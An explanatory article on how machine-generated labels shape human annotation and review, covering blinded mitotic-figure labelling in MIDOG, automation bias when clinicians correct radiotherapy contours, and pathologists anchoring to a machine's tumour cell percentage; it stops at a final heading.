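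Pathologists overlook mitotic figures, which are often rare and faint, and confuse them with look-alikes such as dying cells. In a 2013 competition dataset, two pathologists independently searched the same images and marked 2,038 cells between them, but agreed on only 649. After two more pathologists judged the rest, 1,157 cells counted as mitotic figures, including more than 500 that one of the first two had missed or rejected.

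### The MIDOG procedure

MIDOG (Mitosis Domain Generalization) is a competition for software that finds mitotic figures in images unlike those it trained on, for example from a different scanner or type of tumour. Its organisers held it in 2021, 2022 and 2025. Aubreville, Wilm and colleagues (2023), in *A comprehensive multi-domain dataset for mitotic figure detection*, present the combined training data, called MIDOG++, with images of 503 tumours from people and dogs. Three pathologists labelled them in four steps:

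1. Christof Bertram went through every image twice and marked the mitotic figures, along with a roughly similar number of look-alikes.
2. The team trained a detection network, RetinaNet, on his marks and used it to search for cells he had missed. They set its threshold very low, so that it proposed anything that looked even slightly like a mitotic figure. According to Aubreville, Stathonikos and colleagues (2022), in *Mitosis domain generalization in histopathology images*, Bertram then sorted these candidates, and the vast majority were not mitotic figures.
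3. Software cut out a square of 128 by 128 pixels, about 30 micrometres wide, around each cell. Robert Klopfleisch sorted these crops into mitotic figures and look-alikes. The file names contained only an identification number, so he saw neither Bertram's label nor whether a person or the network had proposed the cell.
4. If the two disagreed, Taryn Donovan decided, also without seeing the earlier labels.

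In step 2, the network searched only images it had not trained on. In training, a cell that Bertram had missed counts as background, so the network would have learned to ignore it. The team split the images into three parts, trained the network on two, had it search the third, and repeated this until it had searched all three.

The look-alikes in step 1 help with blinding. If every crop showed a cell that Bertram considered a mitotic figure, Klopfleisch could guess the expected answer. Because the pile also contains Bertram's look-alikes and the network's many false candidates, he can infer very little from a crop's presence there.

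### Why the network can't decide a label

In MIDOG, a cell that the network proposes is labeled a mitotic figure only if two pathologists say it is one. An automatic outline, by contrast, can enter the final labels just because nobody changed it. The network only adds candidates for the pathologists to review, whereas fusion with STAPLE would also have counted its output as a vote.

Blinding also protects the second and third readers from automation bias, because they can't defer to the machine if they don't know which cells it proposed. Bertram knew which ones it proposed, so the network could have influenced his label. But a wrong cell would be accepted only if Klopfleisch or Donovan made the same mistake.

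The network still affects the dataset by determining which extra cells the pathologists look at. A false candidate takes them only a moment to check, but they never vote on a cell that neither Bertram nor the network picks out.

### How many cells the detector added

Much the same team had used machine candidates on three datasets before MIDOG. *A large-scale dataset for mitotic figure assessment on whole slide images* (Bertram, Aubreville and colleagues, 2019) covers skin tumours from dogs, and *A completely annotated whole slide image dataset of canine breast cancer* (Aubreville, Bertram and colleagues, 2020) covers breast tumours from dogs. *Are pathologist-defined labels reproducible?* (Bertram, Veta and colleagues, 2020) presents new labels for TUPAC16, a competition dataset of human breast cancer.

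| Dataset | Mitotic figures found by people alone | After review of machine candidates | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog skin tumours, 32 slides | 42,465 | 44,880 | 5.7% |
| Dog breast tumours, 21 slides | 13,342 | 14,151 | 6.1% |
| TUPAC16 training images | 1,898 | 1,999 | 5.3% |

The gain was similar each time, even though a pathologist had already screened the images twice. The percentage gain was larger on slides with few mitotic figures. On the dog breast slide with the fewest, the count rose from 47 to 61 (30%), while on the slide with the most it rose by 4%.

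Most candidates were wrong, as expected with such a low threshold. For TUPAC16, the network proposed 5,824 cells. Bertram and colleagues report that the pathologists accepted 2.4% of them, but the count of mitotic figures rose by only 101, or 1.7% of the candidates. In the dog breast tumours, about 8% of the cells added at this stage were mitotic figures.

### How often the pathologists disagreed

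In MIDOG++, Bertram and Klopfleisch disagreed on 20% of the 26,288 cells. Donovan called 52.5% of these disputed cells mitotic figures. This almost even split suggests that most of the disagreements arose because the cells were hard to classify, not because one of the first two readers slipped. The share she called mitotic figures ranged from 22% in soft tissue sarcomas to 70% in mast cell tumours.

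Consulting the third pathologist only on disputed cells gives the same result as a majority vote of all three, because two matching labels already form a majority. It spares her four-fifths of the work. About 23% of the final mitotic figures have that label because of her vote.

A pathologist's standard can also drift over a long project. To check for this, Aubreville and colleagues used a network to arrange all 50,286 cells from the dog breast tumours on one large image, with similar cells close together. Bertram reviewed it and changed 1,392 labels. Klopfleisch then saw the changed cells as separate crops, and he and a third reader reversed 109 of the changes.

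### What relabelling did to measured performance

For the original TUPAC16 labels, two pathologists searched the images independently, and two others judged the cells on which they disagreed. The old and new labels still agreed on only 1,239 mitotic figures. The new set added 760 and dropped 313. The new team settled its disagreements by discussion, without a third reader.

Bertram and colleagues then trained the same type of network on each set of labels and tested it on images held back from training. The table shows the F1 scores.

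| Labels used for training | Tested on the original labels | Tested on the new labels, without machine candidates | Tested on the new labels, with machine candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.549 | 0.587 | 0.563 |
| New, with machine candidates | 0.555 | 0.719 | 0.735 |

Training on the new labels barely raised the score when the network was tested against the original labels. The large rise, from 0.549 to 0.735, appeared only when the same team had labelled both the training and the test images. The new labels are therefore more consistent with each other and easier to learn, but not necessarily closer to the truth. The machine's candidates account for little of the rise, because the score was already 0.719 on test labels that left them out.

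The dog skin tumour data give cleaner evidence that the candidates help. A two-stage detector, tested on labels made by people alone, scored 0.786 when its training labels were also made by people alone and 0.810 when they included the accepted candidates.

### Checking the vote with a second stain

For the 2022 competition, the organisers made a second set of test labels using PHH3, an antibody stain that turns dividing cells brown. They washed the H&E dyes out of the slides, stained the same tissue with PHH3 and scanned it again (Aubreville, Stathonikos and colleagues, 2023, *Domain generalization across tumor types, laboratories, and species*). One expert could then overlay the two images and label the cells. This worked for 98 of the 100 test cases.

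| Labels made from H&E alone | Precision: share of its mitotic figures that the PHH3-assisted labels confirm | Recall: share of the PHH3-assisted mitotic figures it includes | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertram | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Klopfleisch | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Majority of three | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The majority vote did better overall than either pathologist, though only slightly better than Bertram. It still missed 29% of the mitotic figures that the expert identified with PHH3. Nearly nine in ten of these looked borderline in H&E, often because the cell was out of focus or resembled a dying one. Only about 1% were clear mitotic figures that the pathologists should have recognised. The search therefore seems to have found almost all the obvious cells, and most of the remaining error comes from judging the difficult ones.

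The PHH3-assisted labels are not a perfect reference either. They come from one person, and the stain is weaker in the last phase of division. It also marks some cells at the start of division, before any change is visible in H&E. The 2022 expert left out cells with no visible change, but the stain could still influence borderline decisions. *Information mismatch in PHH3-assisted mitosis annotation leads to interpretation shifts* examines this problem by comparing detectors trained on each kind of label. A label that depends on PHH3 may be biologically correct but impossible to learn from the H&E image, which is all the software receives.

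### Cells that nobody proposes

The network in step 2 learned what a mitotic figure looks like from Bertram's marks. If he tends to miss a certain kind, the network will probably miss it too, much as TotalSegmentator's successors left the same gap at the end of every rib. Later programs can reveal some of these omissions. After the 2021 competition, the organisers examined "false alarms" that most of the 13 programs had raised and concluded that several were probably mitotic figures missing from the reference.

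The 2025 competition reduced this risk by replacing the detector with the PHH3 stain, which doesn't depend on earlier labels. *Mitosis Detection in the Wild* (Aubreville, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bertram searched the new test images with the stain as a guide, and could also mark cells that looked like mitotic figures but had not turned brown. As before, a second pathologist judged blinded H&E crops and a third broke ties. The first two readers agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.48.

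The new images also cover parts of the slide where a pathologist would not normally count. In areas that Bertram's team chose because they contain many look-alikes, the programs' rate of false alarms more than tripled. The organisers kept the labels from 2022 for 100 of the 122 regions with the densest mitotic figures, so the comparison mixes two ways of finding cells, but the labels alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

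### A crop without its surroundings

A crop 30 micrometres wide shows one cell and little of the tissue around it. With the whole image, a pathologist can see whether the neighbouring cells are dying. If they are, a dark, shrunken nucleus is less likely to belong to a dividing cell. Only Bertram, of the three readers, had the whole image, which may explain some of the 20% disagreement.

Pathologists can be blinded without such tight crops. For the dog skin tumours, Klopfleisch saw each marked cell in its place on the slide, with only its label hidden. Seeing where Bertram had marked cells could have biased him, but Bertram and colleagues considered it a greater risk that he would miss rare cells if he searched alone.

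### When two out of three are wrong

Voting improves on a single reader only if the readers are usually right. If three pathologists judge a cell independently and each has an 80% chance of being correct, the majority is correct 90% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, as might happen with an early mitotic figure that resembles a dying cell, the majority is correct 35% of the time. The MIDOG pathologists also agreed on criteria beforehand, which makes their labels more consistent but also makes shared mistakes more likely.

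The same few people label much of the data in this field. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning and Vision Foundation Models for Atypical vs. Normal Mitosis* (2025), Bertram, Klopfleisch and Donovan were three of the five experts who labelled the cells. *A Subphase-Labeled Mitotic Dataset for AI-powered Cell Division Analysis* adds the phase of division to every mitotic figure in MIDOG++. One trained expert assigned the phases without a vote, and the original three pathologists had chosen which cells to include.

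Researchers still test new software on the original labels, including any the pathologists got wrong. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) tests its models on the 1,721 mitotic figures and 2,714 look-alikes from MIDOG++'s human breast tumours.

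## Radiotherapy contours: how much of a machine's error survives correction

The pathologists who labelled cells for MIDOG voted without knowing which ones a machine had proposed. In radiotherapy departments, one clinician usually reviews the software's outline for a patient awaiting treatment, changes what looks wrong and approves the rest. Two research groups have recently measured how much of the software's error remains afterwards.

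### What a few millimetres do to the dose

A treatment plan depends on two kinds of contour. Target contours show where the dose should go, and the others mark the organs at risk, such as the bladder and rectum in a man with prostate cancer. To define the target, an oncologist outlines the clinical target volume, which covers the visible tumour and any suspected spread, then adds a margin to form the planning target volume (PTV). The margin is needed because organs move and the patient's position varies between sessions. Planning software then searches for beams that give the full dose to the PTV while keeping each organ below its dose limit.

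The dose drops steeply at the edge of the target, so a plan can pass its dose check because the contour is a few millimetres too small. Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, deliberately gave four automatic prostate cancer plans a margin of 3 mm, when the hospital's rule was 4 mm towards the rectum and 6 mm in every other direction. At least 98% of the prostate PTV was supposed to receive 57 gray (Gy, the unit of radiation dose). The plans met this goal on the PTVs with the small margin, with a median of 59.0 Gy, but the median on the correct PTVs was only 56.2 Gy.

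A faulty organ contour can hide an overdose in the same way. In *Clinical evaluation of novel deep learning‐based auto‐segmentation software*, Tozuka, Saito and colleagues (2026) calculated the dose to the rectum and bladder in 34 men's treatment plans twice, once with the contours that doctors had approved and once with the software's uncorrected ones. In one man, the software's contour made the dose to the most heavily irradiated 2% of the rectum look 4.25 Gy lower than it was, so a plan that broke the limit appeared to meet it. False alarms, which at least make somebody look at the plan again, were more common, affecting the rectum in seven men and the bladder in five.

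### The rule that a clinician approves the contour

Regulators have dealt with such errors by requiring a person to check. *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy* (Guberina, Khouya and colleagues, 2026) summarises the rules for systems that adapt a treatment to the patient's anatomy on the day. US and European regulators have cleared these systems as assistants. A qualified clinician must review and approve the software's contours, and a physician and a medical physicist must both approve the new plan. This check works only if the clinician can judge the software's contours without being swayed by them.

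The EU's AI Act calls this weakness automation bias. Article 14 requires high-risk AI systems to allow effective human oversight. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the manufacturer must supply the system in a way that enables its overseers to remain aware of their possible tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", and to disregard, override or reverse that output.

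These duties don't apply to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law from July, gives late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons for changing the timetable. According to the law firm CMS, the new date for AI built into regulated products, including medical devices, is 2 August 2028. The rules could change again before then, because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to make the medical device rules the main framework for such products, as Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) explains.

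Lawyers also disagree about how much a duty to be aware of automation bias can achieve. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* points out that such a duty is hard to enforce, and that the Act focuses on manufacturers and neglects design and working conditions as causes of the bias.

### The Essen experiment

University Hospital Essen in Germany, where Guberina and colleagues work, treats some bladder cancers with online adaptive radiotherapy. A bladder changes shape from day to day, so ordinary treatment uses margins of more than 10 mm around the target. In the adaptive method, staff scan the patient on the treatment couch, and software transfers the target contour from the planning scan to the new one. A radiation oncologist corrects the contour, and the software computes a new plan while the patient stays on the couch. An accurate contour at each session would allow a smaller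 margin and spare more healthy tissue.

The software transfers the target by registration. It calculates how the earlier scan must shift and stretch to match the new one, then applies the same changes to the contour. Neural networks outline the bladder and rectum on the new scan to guide the stretching.

The researchers wanted to know whether the quality of the transferred contour still mattered after a physician had corrected it. Two of them, who did no correcting, screened 213 treatment sessions, each with one scan from before the new plan was made and one from after. They transferred the target between the two scans with two registration methods, one based on the contours of the bladder and rectum and one that also used image brightness.

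They then chose 13 patches of the target's surface, each between 1 and 25 cm², where the two methods' edges were more than 5 mm apart. Every patch lay near a landmark, such as the pubic bone or a calcified spot in the prostate, so they could line up the two scans at the landmark and copy the correct edge across as the reference.

Thirteen physicians corrected the targets on the ten scans that contained these patches. They worked with the earlier scan and its approved contour beside the new one, as they would in the clinic. Over three sessions, each physician received every scan three times, each time with a contour from a different method. The third method copied the contour across without stretching it. The physicians didn't know which method they were correcting, the order was random, and they had up to 100 minutes for each session of ten scans.

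The researchers scored each corrected patch by its mean distance to agreement, which is the average distance from points on one surface to the nearest point on the other. A score of 0 mm means that the two surfaces coincide. Unlike the Dice coefficient, this measure gives an error in millimetres, so it suits a small patch of a large contour.

### How much error was left

Thirteen physicians each corrected the contours from two registration methods on 13 patches, giving 169 comparisons between the methods. In 151 of these (89.4%), the contour that started further from the reference was still further away after correction. If the physicians had fully corrected both contours, only small random errors would have remained, and each method would have come out worse about half the time.

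The physicians did see that something was wrong. In 119 of the comparisons, they made the larger change to the worse contour, but it wasn't large enough to make that contour as accurate as the other. Suppose one contour is 10 mm off and another is 4 mm off, and a physician moves each edge 30% of the way to the right place. The worse contour moves 3 mm and the better one only 1.2 mm, but they are still 7 mm and 2.8 mm off.

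Guberina and colleagues plotted the error after physicians' corrections against the error before. The slope was 0.70, so on average about 70% of the original error remained. The slope varied a great deal between physicians. The most effective one left 43% of the error, and the least effective had a slope of 1.03, which means no improvement on average.

Experience helped only a little. Physicians with two to four years of contouring experience left about 13 percentage points less of the error uncorrected than those with under two years. Those with more than four years did no better than those with two to four.

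The researchers also merged all 13 corrected contours with STAPLE, but the merged contour still had 62% of the error, which was not significantly better than the average physician's result. Merging helped little because the physicians had all started from the same faulty contour and corrected it too little, leaving errors on the same side.

Although nobody drew the targets unaided, the design shows that the machine's contour influenced the final one. The same physician corrected the same place on the same scan from different starting contours and produced different final contours. If a blurry edge had been the only cause, they would have scattered around one position whatever the starting contour.

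The experiment can't show why the physicians stopped early. They may have been anchored to the draft, short of time, or satisfied that the contour was good enough. A physician who can't see the edge clearly might also leave the draft alone because she has no better guess. The physicians usually changed the worse contour more, so they were already checking critically. The remedy in Article 14, a reminder about automation bias, may therefore not have made them move the edge far enough.

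### The dose, and how far the result applies

Guberina and colleagues also calculated the dose to the slivers of target that lay outside the contour. Before correction, with a 3 mm margin, 5 of the 13 slivers received less than 95% of the intended dose. After correction, the number fell to 3 with the same 3 mm margin, 2 with a 5 mm margin and 1 with a 7 mm margin. They conclude that the bladder target needs a 7 mm margin, because the margin has to cover the errors that remain after physicians' corrections.

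The slivers are small, with a median volume of 1.4% of the target. Much of the underdose will even out over a course of treatment if the error falls in a different place each day, but not if the software makes the same error every day, for instance because the bladder always fills between the two scans. The calculation after correction also used the merged contour of all 13 physicians, whereas a real patient gets corrections from only one.

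The researchers measured the 70% figure at places they picked because two methods disagreed there by more than 5 mm. A typical contour has far fewer errors of that size. They also looked at the rest of each target's surface, where the two methods differed by a median of 1.8 mm, and about 75% of that difference survived correction. They had no reference for those areas, so they could not tell which method was closer to the truth. The starting contour evidently influenced the result there too, although leaving a difference of 1 or 2 mm may be sensible.

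The experiment is strong evidence that people under-correct large errors in a contour they are given, but weaker evidence about the exact percentage of the error that other physicians would leave with other software. The faulty contours came from registration, not from a neural network that recognises the target itself. All 13 physicians worked at one hospital, and they edited the contours by hand, unlike nnInteractive's users.

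### Two oncologists who agreed more and were less accurate

Arjmandi and colleagues tested Limbus, a commercial program that recognises organs directly. Two oncologists, each with more than ten years' experience, outlined the prostate and nearby organs by hand on scans of 15 patients. Two months later they corrected the contours Limbus had drawn on the same scans. They did each task twice, at least two weeks apart. The researchers told them there were 30 patients, so that they would not realise they were seeing the same 15 again.

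When both oncologists started from the software's contour, their prostate targets became much more alike. The Dice score between them rose from 0.78 to 0.89. The 95th percentile Hausdorff distance, roughly the largest gap between their edges, fell from 15.9 mm to 4.7 mm.

A panel of one radiologist and two other oncologists then agreed on a reference contour for each patient. The researchers added ten patients for this comparison. The table shows the Dice scores against the panel's contours.

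| Contour | Prostate, first oncologist | Prostate, second oncologist | Bladder, first oncologist | Bladder, second oncologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Software, then corrected | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Drawn by hand | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

For the prostate, both oncologists did significantly worse when correcting the software's contour than when drawing by hand. Their corrections closed only about two-thirds of the gap between the software's score and their unaided score. For the bladder, the software's contour was already as good as theirs, so staying close to it did no harm.

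The study was small, with two oncologists, one program and one hospital, and the differences for the prostate were barely statistically significant. But the order of the tasks makes the result more convincing. The oncologists outlined every patient by hand before they saw the software's version, so any memory of the scans should have helped them correct it.

The dose results again show that a wrong contour can make a plan look better than it is. The researchers designed a plan for the panel's contour in nine patients per oncologist, then measured how well the same beams covered the oncologists' own contours. In one patient, the hand-drawn contour matched the panel's better than the corrected one did, with Dice scores of 0.84 and 0.79. Yet the beams appeared to cover the corrected contour better, delivering at least 65.1 Gy to 95% of it, compared with 62.0 Gy for the hand-drawn one. The corrected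 contour was too small in the middle of the prostate, so a larger share of it fell inside the beams.

When the researchers made a new plan for each contour, every plan met the hospital's criteria. This is only partly reassuring, because planning software can usually cover whatever target it is given. Court and colleagues' plans with the wrong margin had also met their goals on the PTVs used to make them.

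### Why agreement can rise without accuracy

The prostate result looks contradictory, but simple arithmetic can produce it. Suppose that a doctor's final edge is a mixture of the machine's edge and the one she would have drawn unaided. If k is the share that comes from the machine, then:

final edge = k × machine's edge + (1 − k) × her own edge

A second doctor who corrects the same draft gets the same first term. When we subtract one doctor's final edge from the other's, that term cancels out:

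distance between the doctors = (1 − k) × distance between their own edges

The machine's error doesn't change how much the doctors differ, but it shifts both of their contours. The table gives an invented example with k = 0.7, close to the Essen average. Unaided, one doctor would draw the edge 2 mm too far out and the other 3 mm too far in.

| Starting point | First doctor's error | Second doctor's error | Distance between them | Average error |
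|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank scan | 2.0 mm outwards | 3.0 mm inwards | 5.0 mm | 2.5 mm |
| Draft that is 6 mm too far in | 3.6 mm inwards | 5.1 mm inwards | 1.5 mm | 4.35 mm |
| Draft that is exactly right | 0.6 mm outwards | 0.9 mm inwards | 1.5 mm | 0.75 mm |

Doctors agree with each other equally closely whether they start from the bad draft or the perfect one, so a study that measures only agreement would give both programs the same score.

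In a Korean study, *Comprehensive clinical evaluation of deep learning-based auto-segmentation for radiotherapy*, Chung, Chang and Kim (2023) asked ten oncologists from six hospitals to outline organs and targets on one scan of a patient with cervical cancer, first by hand and then starting from a network's contours. The median time fell from 82 to 51 minutes. For the right kidney, the oncologists' contours became more consistent but less accurate. The standard deviation between oncologists fell from 6.0 mm to 1.4 mm, while the distance from the reference rose from 9.5 mm to 19.4 mm.

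Averaged over all structures, the Dice score against the reference rose from 0.76 to 0.82. The reference was a hand-drawn contour from the developers' own hospital, where one expert had outlined every scan used to train the network, so the network would steer people towards that expert's habits. All but one of the participants noted that the targets differed from those their own hospitals would draw. Part of the rise therefore probably came from participants adopting another hospital's conventions, which makes contours more uniform but is useful only if those conventions are better.

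### A blind test that found no bias

Casati, Piffer and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical validation of an automatic atlas‐based segmentation tool for male pelvis CT*, looked for bias and found none. They tested an older type of program, which copies contours from similar earlier patients. Five oncologists outlined the bladder, rectum, lymph nodes and thigh bones of six patients, both by hand and by correcting the program's contours. Correction reduced the time per patient from 35.5 to 19.5 minutes and made the oncologists' contours more alike.

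To check for bias, four of the oncologists later judged contours without knowing who had drawn them or how. Each saw their own hand-drawn and corrected contours mixed with other people's, and decided whether each one was acceptable or needed correction. This produced 96 pairs of verdicts:

| | Hand-drawn contour accepted | Hand-drawn contour rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected contour accepted | 81 | 8 |
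| Corrected contour rejected | 4 | 3 |

The researchers compared the verdicts with McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs where the two contours got different answers. These 12 of the 96 pairs split 8 to 4 in favour of the corrected contours, with a p-value of 0.39, so chance could easily explain the difference. With only 12 pairs, the split would have had to be at least 10 to 2 to be statistically significant. Casati and colleagues acknowledge that any bias was too small to detect with a sample of this size.

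The test also differed from the Essen experiment in that it measured whether a contour was acceptable, and a contour can be a few millimetres off and still look acceptable. The judges had made the corrections themselves, so an oncologist who overlooked an error while editing could easily overlook it again while judging. Casati and colleagues did report that the corrected contours were closer to a reference, but they had made that reference by merging those same corrected contours. As the arithmetic above shows, contours that share a starting point will be close to their own average.

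Still, the result is useful counterevidence, because blind acceptance tests can detect worse contours. In the Korean study, participants accepted 86% of the hand-drawn contours as they were but only 66% of the network's uncorrected ones. Casati and colleagues had also put considerable effort into tuning their program to the hospital's own practice. If a draft is nearly right, the final contour will have little error even if the doctor leaves most of the draft's error in place.

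### What the wider literature measures

*Inter-observer variability in radiotherapy contouring with the use of autocontouring software* (Darby, Kilgour and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 studies in which several people edited automatic contours. Nearly all found that the editors agreed with each other more than when they drew contours by hand. The benefit was most consistent for organs with clear edges, such as the lungs, bladder and thigh bones. It was smaller and less reliable for structures such as the area left after prostate removal and the lymph nodes near the breast. Differences between editors remained in every study.

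The reviewers conclude that automatic contouring markedly improves consistency, but they warn that consistency does not guarantee accuracy, because people who agree may share a systematic error. They call on hospitals to test software thoroughly before using it and to keep monitoring it afterwards. They could not pool the results because the studies used too many different measures and references.

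Darby and colleagues count only one of the 25 studies, by Arjmandi and colleagues, as an explicit assessment of automation bias. Casati and colleagues' blind test, also among the 25, arguably qualifies too. Several studies compared each editor with a consensus of the edited contours, a design in which all editors score better if they stay close to the draft. Darby and colleagues' review appeared a month before the Essen study and does not include it.

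### Whether the next check catches the error

After the oncologist approves the contours, a medical physicist reviews the finished plan. Court and colleagues tested how well this second check works when software has done almost everything else. They used a prototype of the Radiation Planning Assistant, a system meant for hospitals in low- and middle-income countries. A user enters the prescribed dose and the margins, and the software draws the contours and designs the plan.

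Five physicists reviewed 20 prostate plans as they would in normal work, without being told what to look for. They had the hospital's written rules, including the correct margins, but not the form on which the user had entered the settings. Four plans had an incorrect margin of 3 mm, and two had a prescription of 66 Gy where the rules required 60 Gy. One plan had both errors.

They caught 80% of the wrong prescriptions and never flagged a correct one. The margins were much harder:

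| Physicist | Wrong margins caught, out of 4 | Correct margins flagged as wrong, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 14 |
| B | 4 | 11 |
| C | 4 | 6 |
| D and E | 0 | 0 |

Physicists D and E did not comment on margins. The other three caught every error, but they flagged so many correct plans that their warnings were of little use. Physicist A objected to 18 of the 20 plans. In a clinic, colleagues would soon stop taking such warnings seriously.

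Two of the three had measured the margins by hand on the screen, which is difficult because a margin runs in three dimensions around an irregular shape. The third had redrawn the margin in the hospital's planning system. Different programs expand the same contour in slightly different ways, so a correct margin can look wrong.

Court and colleagues then tried two aids. In half of the plans, the name of each PTV stated whether its margin was standard, but the reviewers hardly seemed to notice. Later, the researchers added a second contour, expanded by 5 mm, to ten of the plans as a visual guide, but this did not reduce the false alarms.

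The study had only five reviewers, all from one hospital, and four plans with a wrong margin. The errors came from the person filling in the form, and the software applied them as entered. Even so, the reviewers had much the same task as the Essen physicians, which was to notice that an edge was a few millimetres out of place on a plan that otherwise looked normal.

The participants suggested several changes, which nobody has yet tested properly. They ranked preventing errors above improving review. The system could fill in each hospital's usual margins by default and warn users when they change one. Planning systems could also check margins automatically. That should work because the hospital has written down the right margins. But there is no such reference for the edge of a bladder target on a particular day, so the software couldn't check the physician's correction.

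## Tumour cell percentages: how far pathologists move towards the machine's number

The physicians in Essen moved a faulty edge only part of the way to the right place. Such shifts are easier to measure when the label is a single number, because nobody has to choose which part of a contour to compare. Rosbach and colleagues used the tumour cell percentage to measure how far pathologists move from their own estimate towards a machine's.

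### Why a few percentage points can matter

The tumour cell percentage is the share of cells in a tissue sample that are tumour cells. Pathologists estimate it before a laboratory tests the tissue's DNA for mutations, and the test result can decide which drugs the patient gets. Normal cells dilute the tumour's DNA, so the test can miss a mutation if the percentage is too low. The minimum varies by test. It is 25% for direct sequencing, a long-established way of reading DNA, and 20% for the test in *Clinical Utility of Broad-Panel Profiling in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer*.

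An error in either direction can harm the patient, according to *Estimating Tumor Proportion in Smear Slides for Reliable Molecular Analysis*. If a pathologist puts a poor sample above the limit, the laboratory may report no mutation when there is one. If she puts a good sample below it, the patient may have another, unnecessary biopsy.

The percentage of tumour cells is hard to judge by eye. *Neoplastic cell percentage estimation in tissue samples for molecular oncology* (Dufraing, van Krieken and colleagues, 2019) advises pathologists to base their estimate on the number of nuclei, not the area that cells cover. Large tumour cells stand out more than small immune cells, although both contain a similar amount of DNA. If 25 of 100 cells are tumour cells, and each covers three times the area of a normal cell, the tumour cells make up half of the total cell area. A pathologist who judges by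 area will then estimate 50% instead of 25%.

In *The estimation of tumor cell percentage for molecular testing by pathologists* (2014), nine pathologists sorted 47 lung tumour slides into 11 categories of tumour cell percentage, most of them ten percentage points wide. The lowest and highest answers for the same slide were 6.3 categories apart on average. When a slide had less than 20% tumour cells, 38% of the answers put it above 20%.

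### The same 20 images, two weeks apart

Rosbach and colleagues recruited 25 pathologists, two trainees and one other member of pathology staff. More than half had over 15 years of experience. In the first session, they estimated the tumour cell percentage in 20 images of breast and bowel tumours without help. Two weeks later they saw the same images with the machine's percentage and the cells it had detected. In each session, a countdown limited them to ten seconds each for half of the images. They also rated their confidence in every answer.

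The machine was a working detection network that sorted cells into tumour and other, then calculated the percentage of tumour cells. It had been trained on only one of the three collections that supplied the images. It did very well on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The researchers used its real output instead of inventing answers because they wanted to see how people respond to realistic mistakes.

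The researchers compared each answer with reference labels for the individual cells. They scored it by its distance from the reference in percentage points and by whether it fell on the same side of 25% as the reference. By the second measure, an answer of 90% is correct for an image with 30% tumour cells, but an answer of 24% is wrong for an image with 26%.

### Weight of advice

Psychologists who study how people take advice usually measure it with the weight of advice:

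weight of advice = (final − own) / (machine − own)

Here "own" is the person's unaided estimate, "machine" is the advice and "final" is the answer given after seeing it. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely.

Suppose an image contains 30% tumour cells. A pathologist first estimates 30%, sees the machine's estimate of 15%, and settles on 22%. The weight is (22 − 30) / (15 − 30), or 0.53, so she has moved just over half of the way to the machine's number. Her answer is now below the 25% threshold, although the true percentage is above it. With the same weight, a pathologist who first estimated 60% and saw a machine estimate of 45% would end at 52%. The same 8-point shift would make no difference to the DNA test in her case, because 52% is still above the threshold.

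The formula divides by zero when the machine's number equals the person's first answer. When the two are close, a small change in the person's answer produces a very large weight. Many researchers cut off values below 0 or above 1, which can distort the average. Rosbach and colleagues instead began with a version that always lies between 0 and 1. It divides the distance between the person's two answers by that same distance plus the distance from the final answer to the machine's. The table compares the two measures on invented answers.

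| Own | Machine | Final | Weight of advice | Version that stays between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 22% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 30% | 31% | 35% | 5.00 | 0.56 |
| 30% | 15% | 45% | −1.00 | 0.33 |
| 30% | 30% | 35% | undefined | 0.50 |

The second version never gives an extreme value, but it doesn't show whether the pathologist moved towards or away from the machine's number. In the third row, the pathologist moved away from it and still scores 0.33 for reliance.

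### The regression

Rosbach and colleagues consider regression generally preferable to such ratios, and they used it to test whether the pull was real. Rearranging the formula for the weight of advice, with w for the weight, gives:

final = (1 − w) × own + w × machine

This is the same kind of mixture as the one that explained why two oncologists can agree more and be less accurate. A regression looks for the two multipliers that fit all the answers best:

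final = constant + b₁ × own + b₂ × machine + the participant's own offset + error

The offset allows for people who tend to give high or low answers. The equation doesn't divide by the gap between the person's answer and the machine's, so a near match no longer produces extreme values. It also keeps the direction of each change. The researchers took a positive b₂ as the sign of anchoring.

| Answers included | b₁, weight of the person's own estimate | b₂, weight of the machine's estimate |
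|---|---|---|
| All 560 assisted answers | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Without the countdown | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| With the countdown | 0.50 | 0.48 |

Participants gave slightly more weight to their own first estimates than to the machine's in their final answers, and the countdown narrowed this difference in weight. The effect of the countdown is modest. If the machine's number drops by 15 points, the final answer drops by about 6 points without the countdown and about 7 with it.

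### Better on average, with some correct answers overturned

The machine's help made the estimates more accurate overall. The average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

For the DNA test, the important thing is which side of the threshold the estimate falls on. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) published this part of the results in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, before the longer paper added the regression. In 67 of the 560 assisted answers, the participant's estimate moved across the threshold to the machine's side. In 29 of these, the machine was right and the change corrected a mistake. In the other 38, the participant had been right alone and was wrong after seeing the machine's number. These 38 answers are the 7% that the researchers report as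 automation bias. Earlier studies in other medical specialties found 6% to 11%.

More answers moved to the wrong side of the test's cutoff than to the right side, even though the average error fell. This is possible because an answer can become more accurate without crossing the cutoff. If an image has 60% tumour cells, for example, changing an answer from 40% to 50% lowers the average error but makes no difference to the test.

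The 7% also understates how often people gave up a correct answer for the machine's wrong one, because it is a share of all 560 answers. This could only happen when the person was right and the machine was wrong. If there were 150 such cases, participants changed their answer in about a quarter of them.

### Time pressure, experience and confidence

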